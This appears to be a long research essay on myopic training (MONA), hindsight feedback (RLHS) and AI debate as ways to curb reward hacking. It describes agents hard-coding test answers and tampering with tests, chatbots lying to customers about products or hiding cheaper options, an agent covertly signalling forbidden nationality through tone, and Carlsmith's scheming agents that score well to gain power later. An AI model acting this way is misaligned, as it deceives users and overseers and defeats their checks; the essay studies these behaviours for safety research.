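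When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in early 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time. It would probably have reduced performance somewhat, and they thought developers could still detect reward hacking and correct it case by case. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that by September 2026 agents were often cheating. The agents wrote programs with the expected test answers built in, or tampered with the tests, sometimes after being explicitly told not to.

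This strengthens the case for changing what training rewards, but MONA would address only part of the problem. One-step training would stop rewarding an agent for weakening a test in one step so that it can pass the test in a later one, as long as the evaluator doesn't approve of the change. It wouldn't address an agent writing the expected answers into its code, because that takes only a single step.

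## Can an agent trained one step at a time still plan ahead?

An agent trained one step at a time can still plan, and its training may reward planning. Suppose an agent gets a new maze in every episode, and an evaluator scores each move by how directly it leads to the exit. The agent can't memorise the right turns, so to predict which turn at the entrance will score highest, it has to trace the corridors ahead, even though nothing that happens after the turn affects that score.

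Safety researchers distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition (short-sighted thinking), and MONA's incentive theorem covers only myopic training. Ngo, Shah and Demski disagreed about the value of one-step training, but all three thought it unlikely to produce short-sighted thinking. Ngo's argument is similar to the maze example. To choose well, an agent has to estimate the values of actions, whether it learns them from an evaluator or works them out from rewards, and either way it will probably have to reason about distant consequences. Shah never counted short-sighted thinking among the benefits of one-step training.

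Demski imagined a long-horizon agent that learns to build things that help it fool its human judge later. If developers then trained a second agent, one step at a time, to copy the first, its training would be myopic by definition, yet it would fool the judge just as well. Demski suggested that a useful notion of myopic training should guarantee that small errors in the scores are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. A one-step horizon doesn't guarantee this if the scores come from a long-horizon agent that has learned to deceive.

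### Planning inside language models

The best direct evidence comes from language models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, a model learns to predict each next token in existing text. Each prediction is scored separately, so this looks like one-step training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on an online forum, distinguishes three things that "myopic" could mean here: the model doesn't anticipate the future at all, it never gives up accuracy now for better predictions later, or its predictions don't account for their own effect on what comes next.

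According to the essay, only the last of these describes what pretraining encourages. Predicting the next move in a chess game well requires working out how the opponent will respond, so thinking ahead improves the current prediction. Pretraining doesn't encourage the second kind of myopia because a model keeps the results of its computation on each token and can use them in later predictions, so training adjusts the earlier computation to help those predictions too. But the model can't improve its score by steering towards easier passages, because the text is already written and continues from the author's word even if the model predicts an easier one. This is less clear when the training text includes the output of language models.

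Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much models prepare for later predictions. If Lᵢ is the error in predicting at position i of a text with n positions, ordinary training adjusts the computation at that position to reduce

Lᵢ + Lᵢ₊₁ + … + Lₙ

The researchers compared this with a myopic version that adjusts the computation to reduce Lᵢ alone. They first invented a task in which a model should transform each number as it arrives and save the result, which is useless at the time but may be needed later. In one version, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, which is not much better than the error of 1.26 from always answering zero.

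On ordinary text, however, the small model GPT-2 had an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that couldn't look back at earlier tokens. Most of what GPT-2 stores for later therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the present token. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

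In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more vivid example from poetry. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the middle to lead up to it. They also activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their tools may have missed some.

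Haiku had further training after pretraining, so this doesn't show that predicting tokens was enough. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions that had only been pretrained. They altered the model's activity at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme. In one model, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change began well before the last word. They also removed the first line and the final word from couplets the models had written. Every model then filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been leading up to it.

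Two other studies found less planning. One of them, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), counts a model as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation shapes the words before it. The study tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When completing "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model could write "an" because it was about to write "accountant", and suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. In couplets, the researchers could steer the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

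Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity of several large models at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. When they replaced its activity at the line break with activity from a different couplet, it switched to the other couplet's rhyme up to 63% of the time. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Relying on that word is closer to remembering a constraint than to choosing an ending in advance. The finding also weakens part of the evidence from Maar and colleagues, because altering a model's activity at that word may only change the sound it has to match. The changes they report in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning.

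These experiments show that a network can settle on an ending and work towards it even though training scores each token separately. The plans concern the model's own text, though, and the rhymes are only about eight tokens away. None of the experiments shows that a model wants anything to happen in the world. But a step in a scheme like MONA can be much longer than a token. If an agent writes several pages of reasoning before it sends an email, training rewards any planning in those pages that improves the email's score.

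Hanna and Ameisen worry that hidden planning could let a model pursue a secret goal without writing anything suspicious. They saw little complex planning in the models they studied, which are much weaker than today's best. They suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more planning than pretraining, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In pretraining, the model continues from the correct word in the existing text even after a bad prediction.

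### Goals beyond the reach of the reward

An agent can plan for a result without wanting it for its own sake. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates goals within the period that training rewards from goals beyond it. Suppose developers let an agent act, watch the results for a month, and then adjust the agent. They can penalise it for ignoring what happens during that month, but not for ignoring distant galaxies in five trillion years, because nothing that happens then can affect the training. If the agent gave up reward this month for the sake of the galaxies, training would discourage that.

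Training therefore doesn't directly push an agent towards goals beyond the rewarded period, whether that period lasts five minutes or a month. However, an agent that acquired such a goal in some other way could keep it as long as it didn't reduce the agent's reward. The agent might even score well on purpose to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Training would then reinforce the good behaviour and leave the goal in place.

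Carlsmith suspects that longer rewarded periods make distant goals more likely, because agents get used to reasoning about distant results. One-step training makes that period as short as possible. But he also considers training that closely resembles MONA, in which a developer uses short episodes and rewards behaviour that looks likely to raise the company's profit over the next year. The actual profit never affects the training. The agent may learn to care about the developer's assessment or about the profit itself, which lies far beyond the rewarded period. If the assessments are good, an agent that cares about profit may even score better, because it doesn't waste time thinking about the assessor.

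In this case, how far ahead the agent learns to look depends more on the evaluator's predictions than on the length of a step. Carlsmith adds that predictions are vaguer than results. The developer may be able to predict that a strategy will make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm many other people. Waiting three years for the results would make it possible to distinguish these outcomes in training. Far-sighted approval may therefore encourage a long-term goal without determining exactly which one.

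This is a drawback of MONA's design, and it supports Byrnes's worry that an agent will develop preferences about the future as it learns to predict approval. We can't tell from the experiments so far how serious it is. For example, when researchers used MONA to train an agent to stop blocking the camera, they observed a change in its behaviour, but its network was too simple to reveal much about the goals of a capable agent.

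### Copying the evaluator instead of pleasing it

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, joined the discussion of Ngo's argument because he wanted agents that think short-sightedly. An agent that never gives up anything now for a later benefit should have no motive to behave well in training only to turn on its developers afterwards. He proposed training such an agent through imitation. The evaluator and the agent answer the same question, and the training program scores the agent by how similar its answer is to the evaluator's.

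In Ngo's example of a novel full of pro-AI propaganda, an agent trained on approval benefits if the propaganda wins over the evaluator. An agent trained to imitate the evaluator doesn't, because the evaluator writes its own paragraph without having read the agent's. Adding propaganda makes the agent's paragraph a worse match unless the evaluator would have written it too. The evaluator may think hard about the effects of its own choices, but it never has to judge the effects of the agent's choices.

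Hubinger had in mind an evaluator called HCH, an idealised person who can consult many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. HCH would be far too slow to run, so an agent would learn to approximate it. Shah replied that HCH presumably chooses its answers because it expects them to serve long-term goals. So the evaluator still needs foresight, and it also has to produce a good answer instead of only recognising one.

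Ngo asked what the agent would learn. To copy someone who is pursuing a goal, it helps to reproduce some of the thinking behind their choices. Training could produce an agent that works out how the evaluator would pursue the goal, or one that pursues the goal as its own. If both give the same answers, they get the same training scores.

Hubinger replied that the two are different even if they often act alike. If the evaluator has an odd habit, a true imitator copies it, whereas an agent with its own goal has no reason to. This partly answers Ngo, because an imitator will score better whenever such habits show up in training. It doesn't help with differences that appear only in situations that training never covered.

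Hubinger and his co-author accept in *Open Problems in Myopia* that myopic training is not sufficient for myopic cognition and that nobody has precisely defined myopic cognition. One of their examples shows why a definition is difficult. At each step, an agent can press a button that gives it 1 point but takes 10 points from the agent at the next step. An agent that cares only about its own step should apparently press, but it may not if it knows that the agent before it reasoned in exactly the same way. If it decides to press, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it decides not to press, its predecessor probably didn't either, and it gets 0. Not pressing also benefits the next agent, even though the agent making the choice doesn't care about it at all.

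This requires an agent that treats its own decision as evidence about someone else's. Hubinger and his co-author suggest looking for decision rules that exclude such reasoning. Ngo's question seems more pressing because it applies to any agent that is good at copying a planner.

### Does a useful objective have to be far-sighted?

Some of Hubinger's critics think that no short-sighted objective could be strong enough to matter. In a later discussion, several of them tried to reconstruct the argument for this claim from Yudkowsky's views. The argument is that if a plan reliably brings about a particular distant result, something must have reasoned about that result. A copy of the planner that leaves out this reasoning can't do the useful work, and a copy that includes it also includes any tendency to deceive that comes with it. On this view, training the copy one step at a time hides the dangerous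 part without removing it.

Hubinger agrees that the agent has to reason about distant consequences, and expects it to use deduction, prediction and search like any other planner. He calls it myopic only in the sense that it has no motive to deceive. He also agrees that a copy of a deceptive planner would be deceptive, so developers have to choose a trustworthy planner to copy. This seems the best answer to the objection. A chess commentator who predicts a grandmaster's next move may have to foresee the attack it prepares, but doesn't have to want either player to win.

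Pretraining is also evidence against the strong form of the objection, because it has produced very useful systems without ever rewarding a model for its effects on the world. This evidence is weaker for the hardest tasks, where developers now usually add training on outcomes.

An imitator could still have a reason to seize more computing power if that would help it imitate better. Hubinger proposes giving it a goal that concerns only its outputs, not the state of the world. He cites a proof by Turner that the general incentive to gather resources disappears when goals are defined over an agent's actions and observations.

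Yudkowsky replied that he expects the copies to be imperfect, and the imperfections to become deadly when huge numbers of copies work together. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to simply training a model until it behaves like the evaluator. He wants a model that is actually trying to imitate, and regards finding a training process that produces one as a separate problem. An agent can predict distant results without wanting them, so the objection fails as a claim about what is possible. It is harder to dismiss as a forecast of what training will produce, because an agent that has adopted the evaluator's goals can earn the same scores as one that only predicts what the evaluator would do.

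## Should the evaluator predict consequences or wait to see them?

An agent that pleases or copies an evaluator also picks up the evaluator's mistakes about the future. One remedy is hindsight feedback, where the evaluator sees an action's real or simulated consequences before judging it. Two groups gave opposite advice about this in early 2025. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) blame evaluators' predictions for making chatbots misleading, and recommend showing evaluators the consequences first. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, warn that judging by consequences brings back the multi-step hacks that one-step training is meant to prevent.

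### Rating a television before it arrives

RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In its main task, a customer asks a shop's chatbot which of three televisions to buy. The chatbot can see each model's features but the customer can't. In one test conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest set with 8K resolution. The listing for the cheapest of the three, at $1,010, didn't specify a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that this set had 8K, and the customer bought it.

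A customer who rates the chatbot at this point will probably be pleased. The rating depends on the customer's prediction about the television, which the chatbot has just influenced. Liang and colleagues argue that training on such ratings rewards whatever makes people optimistic.

They describe the problem by comparing two quantities. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and s the facts about the world, such as the resolution of each television. U(s,z) is the benefit the customer can expect from then on. It depends on z because the customer's beliefs affect what they buy.

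Foresight value = the average of U(s,z) over what the customer believes about s

Hindsight value = the average of U(s,z) over what a separate world model predicts about s

A world model, here a language model, predicts how a situation will develop. Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1. After the chatbot's false claim, the customer is 95% sure that the television has 8K, so its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The world model is given only the listing and assigns 8K a 30% chance, so the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An evaluator who sees outcomes simulated by this model will usually see a disappointed customer.

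The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said about the television. If the world model read the conversation, it could take the chatbot's claim as evidence that the set has 8K and simulate a happy customer, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues therefore propose leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The chatbot can still influence which television the customer buys, but its claims no longer affect which features the simulated television has.

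They conclude that the world model can be inaccurate without giving the chatbot a reason to distort the facts, because the model's errors are the same whatever the chatbot says. This is right about lying to the world model, but the chatbot can still exploit its existing errors. If the world model tends to treat cheap televisions as having every feature, a chatbot can get good ratings by steering customers towards them.

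Liang and colleagues also calculate how long a simulation must run. With rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after N further steps can misstate the difference between two courses of action by at most γ^(N+1)/(1−γ). If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the highest possible return is 10 points, and the error can reach 9 points when N is 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF. The maximum error falls to 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This bound assumes that the consequences shown are the true ones.

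### What customers thought afterwards

Language models filled every role in the training, with a large one, Llama-3.1-70B, acting as customer, evaluator and world model. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfying one. Training for each task used 10,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then measured true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

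The table gives the results for one small chatbot model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What the evaluator saw before comparing | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first chatbot's customers were delighted but ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. The last row supports the claim that a mediocre simulator is still useful, because the small model simulated outcomes less accurately but lost little of the benefit.

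In two further tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while training on simulated outcomes raised true utility. The effects of the shop training also carried over to other subjects. On one set of tests for made-up information, a chatbot model averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on simulated outcomes.

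Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shop chatbots on 200 people. Each person did one shopping task with one chatbot and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
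|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have thought the chatbots were equally good. Ratings given right after the conversation were related to true utility for the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but were not clearly related to it for the other chatbot.

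These are large differences, though the study made hindsight easy. Nobody spent money, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The only consequence people learned about was whether a product had a certain feature, which anyone could have checked in the list the chatbot was using. Raters who saw that list before rating might have done just as well without a simulation. So the study is strong evidence that people shouldn't rate advice they can't check, but weaker evidence that a simulator can replace long-range foresight. Liang and colleagues expect longer, many-stage processes to need more elaborate simulations.

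This may also explain why Shani and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulated endings when they trained a model to teach. The simulation in the shop gave the evaluator a fact that the customer had lacked, while the one in the teaching task mostly gave it a guess at how the lesson would continue.

Hindsight also fails to expose false claims about products the customer didn't buy, and the chatbots learned to exploit this. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so nothing that happened later would reveal the cheaper one. In this version of the training, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, the evaluator learns only about the chosen product. They also tried "oracle" hindsight,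 which gives the evaluator full information. That is easy to arrange in a simulated shop, but real customers seldom find out about the better options they missed.

### When the consequences mislead

Farquhar and colleagues tested the opposite danger in their loan task. In that task, an agent trained one step at a time had left the applicant's nationality out of its summaries, although using it would have earned a higher score.

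In another experiment, the researchers kept the one-step horizon but replaced the model that rated the summaries with a rollout. A frozen copy of Gemini, which no longer learned, read each summary and accepted or rejected the applicant, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on nationality.

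The transcripts from ordinary training show how subtle such a signal can be. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, the agent described this as a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only the teacher's nationality, to English, the agent reported the same figures but warned that they left very little disposable income, and neither summary mentioned nationality.

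The agent learned this because of the scoring. The frozen copy can average at most 0.4 points from a neutral summary, but up to 1 if the tone conveys nationality perfectly and the copy responds to it. Under rollout approval, a slanted summary can therefore earn the agent up to 0.6 extra points in a single step. Freezing the copy stops the two models from developing a code together, but the agent can still learn how the copy reacts to tone.

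The tests-and-code example works the same way. The evaluator could score the tests only after seeing their consequences. The table compares two kinds of prediction with two kinds of hindsight.

| What the score for the tests includes | Thorough tests | Trivial tests | One-step agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound prediction | 0.9 | 0.8 | Thorough tests |
| A mistaken prediction | 0.9 | 0.95 | Trivial tests |
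| A sound prediction, plus the share of its own tests the code passes | 1.5 | 1.8 | Trivial tests |
| A sound prediction, plus the true quality of the code | 1.5 | 1.0 | Thorough tests |

In the third row, the agent still considers one step at a time, but the evaluator has waited and now sees the same totals that misled the long-horizon agent. In the last row, waiting helps because the evaluator learns how well the program really works.

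Most real evidence lies somewhere between the last two rows. Suppose the agent's own test results make up a share w of the evidence the evaluator uses to judge the result, and the true quality makes up the rest. Thorough tests earn 1.5 whatever w is, while trivial tests earn 0.8 + w + 0.2(1−w), or 1.0 + 0.8w, which is more than 1.5 once w exceeds 0.625. In this example, hindsight is safe as long as the agent's tests supply less than about 63% of the evidence.

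Farquhar and colleagues compare their rollout method to decoupled approval, in which the agent takes one action and asks for approval of another, so that it can't gain by corrupting the ratings. Uesato and colleagues, who devised decoupled approval, also trained agents that asked for approval of the action they had just taken, to see whether one-step training would be enough without separating the two actions. The approval scores came from action values that another agent had learned, so the foresight in them came from outcomes that the agent in training couldn't tamper with.

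Decoupled approval wouldn't have stopped the loan agent. If the evaluator rolled out a separate summary that nobody was going to use, a slanted one would still get the higher score. The rating process works as intended in that case, but it measures the wrong thing.

### Six ways to arrive at approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways an evaluator could produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They expect agents to earn higher measured rewards towards the bottom of the list, partly through reward hacking.

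| What the evaluator does | Who predicts what follows | What the agent can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally after the agent's action | The evaluator | The evaluator's misunderstanding of the present action |
| Judges how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The evaluator | The same, and wrong assumptions about what the agent will do next |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | A prediction market, research team or other adviser | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
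| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality | Nobody in reality, otherwise the simulator | Hacks that the evaluator might complete without realising |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The simulator | Any hack that the simulator reproduces |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality and adds up the rewards | Nobody | Everything that ordinary training can exploit |

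The first method is restrictive because the evaluator has to be able to complete the plan. Someone who can't write a piece of software would turn down a good first step towards it. The second method only requires the evaluator to see why the step would help. Farquhar and colleagues used it in their main experiments with language models.

In the fourth method, an agent can begin a hack and nudge the evaluator into finishing it. The loan experiment is an example, with the frozen copy of Gemini in the evaluator's place. RLHS is another, because a simulated customer finishes the task by choosing what to buy. The chatbot that concealed the cheaper dishwasher nudged its customer towards a purchase that would look good afterwards.

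In the fifth, the agent gains nothing from a trick that works only in the real world, because the simulator doesn't reproduce it. Otherwise, its incentives are the same as in ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers could then just as well use ordinary training inside the simulator.

### May the evaluator consult a prediction market?

The third method, the prediction market, is harder to classify, and Farquhar and colleagues have not been consistent about it. People bet on what will happen, and the price serves as a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets, tournaments and whole research projects as ways to put more effort into constructing approval, provided that the evaluator doesn't use the actual outcome. Later in the paper, they warn that traders betting on the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score. The evaluator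 would then reward the hack without knowing about it.

About three months later they took a firmer position in a blog post, writing that an evaluator must not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to predict what will happen and then rate the result, because this would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks. The revised paper still contains both earlier passages.

The firmer position fits their theory better, because they want information about the future to reach the agent only through plans that a trusted person can imagine and approve of. A market that forecasts accurately can break this rule. If traders perfectly forecast the total score in the tests-and-code example, their prices will be 1.5 and 1.8, and the agent will have the same reason to write trivial tests as it would if the evaluator had waited to see the consequences.

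Having the traders bet on whether the customer will be satisfied after six months would help, because thorough tests should then get the higher price. But other ways of producing a satisfied customer, such as persuading them that crashes are normal, would also raise the price, and the evaluator would see only a number. A research team, by contrast, can explain its forecast. If it reports that trivial tests will let bad code through, the evaluator understands the problem and can mark the tests down. So whether the evaluator uses the adviser's reasons or only the conclusion seems to matter more than how powerful the adviser is. Reasons can also mislead, though, if the adviser is much more capable than the evaluator.

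### Grading after the run has finished

Ngo and Shah discussed a similar question in 2020. Ngo had objected that one-step training prevents evaluators from learning from results. If an agent sends an email, a one-step evaluator must immediately judge whether that was a good idea. In ordinary training, the evaluator can give the email a score of zero, then reward the agent once the reply shows how well it worked.

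Shah replied that the evaluator could watch the whole run first, then score each action separately. The agent would still learn from each action's own score. This would need little change, because most training programs already wait for an episode to end before they use its rewards.

Ngo answered that this gives up the protection that one-step training was meant to provide. If an agent takes ten actions that together persuade the evaluator that the final result is wonderful, an evaluator who scores them afterwards will approve of all ten. Those scores reinforce the same actions that ordinary training would reinforce by passing the final reward back through the episode.

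Shah agreed that an evaluator worried about a ten-action manipulation shouldn't wait for all ten actions. But he pointed out that rewards also go wrong in ways that don't involve fooling anyone, as with the racing boat that went in circles.

Both points hold, but the cases differ in how much the evaluator can see afterwards. In MONA's camera task, someone who reviewed the whole grid would see the agent push a box in front of the camera, while someone who reviewed only the camera's footage would see nothing wrong. A review of the full run exposes a hack if the agent's actions haven't affected the review itself.

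Ngo later called this arrangement semi-myopia and thought it worth exploring. It would make one-step training more competitive but would also create more opportunity for manipulation. He also argued that later evidence can help catch a manipulative agent. If an agent changes its plan as soon as its evaluator starts paying closer attention, the original plan was probably suspect. An evaluator who had to score that plan immediately would not have seen the change.

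Ngo acknowledged that developers can wait a week or a month for consequences to appear, but not decades.

### How far the two papers conflict

The two papers address different hacks. A chatbot's lie about a television earns a good rating at once, so it is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent. RLHS evaluates each conversation as a whole, and its chatbots have no later step in which to profit from something they set up earlier.

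The experiments also differ in how far the outcome can be trusted. In the shop, the outcome matched what the customer wanted, apart from cases like the dishwasher. In the loan task, the researchers rigged the outcome to reward something they had forbidden. If the labels had depended only on income and expenses, a slanted summary would have gained the agent nothing, even with rollout approval. The loan experiment therefore shows that hindsight brings back hacking when the measure of success is faulty, but not that hindsight does harm when the measure is sound, which is the situation Liang and colleagues tested.

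The remaining disagreement is about future systems. Farquhar and colleagues think it will be safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step deception by other means, such as giving evaluators AI assistance. They expect very capable agents to find faults in any measure of success, including faults that people can't detect. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as AI systems become better at simulating the world. But a simulator that shows evaluators more accurate consequences also reproduces more of the hacks that work in reality, so hindsight could become both more useful and more dangerous.

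An experiment to decide between them would have to allow both kinds of hack. For example, a shop's chatbot could help a customer write a checklist of requirements and then recommend a television, which the customer checks against the list when it arrives. The chatbot could earn a good immediate rating by lying about the television's resolution. Or it could leave resolution off the checklist and then recommend a cheap set without 8K, which would be rewarded only if it did both.

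One group of chatbots would learn from evaluators who predict how each step will turn out, and another from evaluators who first see a simulated delivery and inspection. In both groups, training would reinforce each step according to its own score. A third group's evaluators would also predict, but could consult the list of features. The researchers would then compare all the purchases with what the customers had originally needed.

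The first group will lie about resolution if Liang and colleagues are right, and the second will learn to write short checklists if Farquhar and colleagues are right. The researchers could also vary how much customers rely on the checklist when they inspect the television, much like the share w in the tests-and-code example. If the second group's checklists stayed complete even when customers checked nothing else, the warning about hindsight would look exaggerated. If the third group were as honest as the second, evaluators in a shop like this would need the facts about the product more than a simulated future.

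## Can debate give the evaluator more foresight?

If an agent can be only as far-sighted as its evaluator, one remedy is to help the evaluator. The prediction market in the previous section did this poorly because its traders could foresee a problem without reporting it. In a debate, a second AI is rewarded for persuading the evaluator that the first AI's proposal is bad, so it has a reason to point out problems it foresees.

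Debate grew out of an older idea, iterated amplification, in which the evaluator gets help from copies of the agent. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a simple version. A person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate those answers, and both steps are repeated with the improved model. With perfect imitation, the model would eventually answer like HCH, the idealised person who can consult many copies of themselves.

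Suppose a hospital manager is considering a cheap new supplier for the patient records system. She could ask one copy of the model what the contract says about price, and another how long staff would need to learn the system. This method, called amplification, helps her judge the plan better than she could alone, but she learns only what she thinks to ask about. Hubinger points out that amplification may fall short if people can't always break a hard task into easier ones. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to find questions she missed.

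### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The question can be what an agent should do next, in which case each action gets its own debate. Developers need the debates only during training. Afterwards, the agent can answer without a debate.

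In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument, in which each side picks its strongest reply, instead of covering every argument about Alaska and Bali.

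The scheme relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that's true, Alice's best strategy is to give an answer that Bob can't fault. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

The same reasoning applies to hidden consequences. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, Bob can probably foresee any harm that Alice foresees. She can't offer him anything to keep quiet about it, because whatever helps her in the debate hurts him. But debate won't reveal a harm that neither of them foresees.

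Rohin Shah brought up debate when Ngo asked how anyone could supervise an agent on tasks it does better than people. In Shah's view, the judge and Bob together evaluate Alice, and the judge and Alice together evaluate Bob. Each debater's evaluator therefore has the abilities of a copy of that debater plus those of the judge. Developers still need to train an agent because this combined evaluator is too slow to do the work. But the judge benefits from Bob's foresight only if the judge can tell when Bob is right.

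### A harm three years away

Suppose Alice recommends the cheap supplier. The hospital would save money for three years. Then the introductory price would end and the supplier would triple its charges, but the hospital couldn't afford to leave. A manager judging the plan alone might see only the savings and approve it.

In a debate, Bob says that the hospital will be trapped with the supplier after three years. Alice replies that it can switch to another supplier whenever it likes. Bob says that clause 14 of the contract charges the hospital £5 for every record it takes when it leaves, and that the hospital has two million records. The manager reads clause 14, looks up the number of records, and works out that leaving would cost £10 million, so Bob wins. After enough debates like this, Alice learns to recommend the supplier only if it drops clause 14.

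The manager had to check a sentence in an existing contract and believe that a supplier tends to raise its prices when customers can't leave, but she didn't have to think of the trap herself. Debate seems well suited to delayed harms like this one, which follow from present facts that nobody has connected.

Now suppose the contract lets the hospital leave for free, but the supplier might go bankrupt in the third year. Bob puts the chance at 30% and Alice at 5%. They can cite the supplier's debts, its new customers and the fate of similar firms. The manager can check each of these facts, but they don't settle which estimate is closer. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Whether the supplier will go bankrupt is likewise unknown on the day of the debate, so the manager has to rely on her own sense of how often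 such firms fail, which means she is again supplying the foresight herself.

Forecasts also tend to combine many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice could summarise all the evidence and state her confidence in each piece, so that Bob can attack any piece she overstates. They expect this to work when the pieces simply add up, and are unsure about other cases. They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. That may be the most useful result for the hospital, because a manager who knows that nobody can rule out a bankruptcy can insist on keeping her own weekly copy of the records.

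### Why a short debate could settle a long question

Irving and colleagues support the scheme with an argument from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out, with the result true or false. If Alice gives an answer x to question q and the judge checks it alone, Alice can win when

there is an x such that H(q,x) is true.

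If Bob may reply with y, Alice can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q,x,y) is true.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", so the judge can settle harder questions with the same kind of quick check. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take too long to run in practice.

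To apply this to foresight, suppose the hospital's future followed fixed rules and the manager could check how one day leads to the next. Alice states what condition the hospital will be in after three years, or 1,095 days, and at the halfway point. If her final claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks one that does. Alice then states the hospital's condition at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After at most 11 halvings, they disagree about a single day, which the manager checks.

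Real futures involve chance, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails in that case. Alice could describe the three years quarter by quarter, choosing for each of the 12 quarters a development with an 80% chance. Each step would look reasonable, but if the developments are independent, the chance that all 12 happen is 0.8¹², or about 7%.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) address this by not letting Alice alone decide how chance events turn out. She states a probability for the next event, and each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum. The event happens in the story if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. As long as one debater picks at random, the other can't steer the story. If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, he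 stops the debate and the judge checks that probability.

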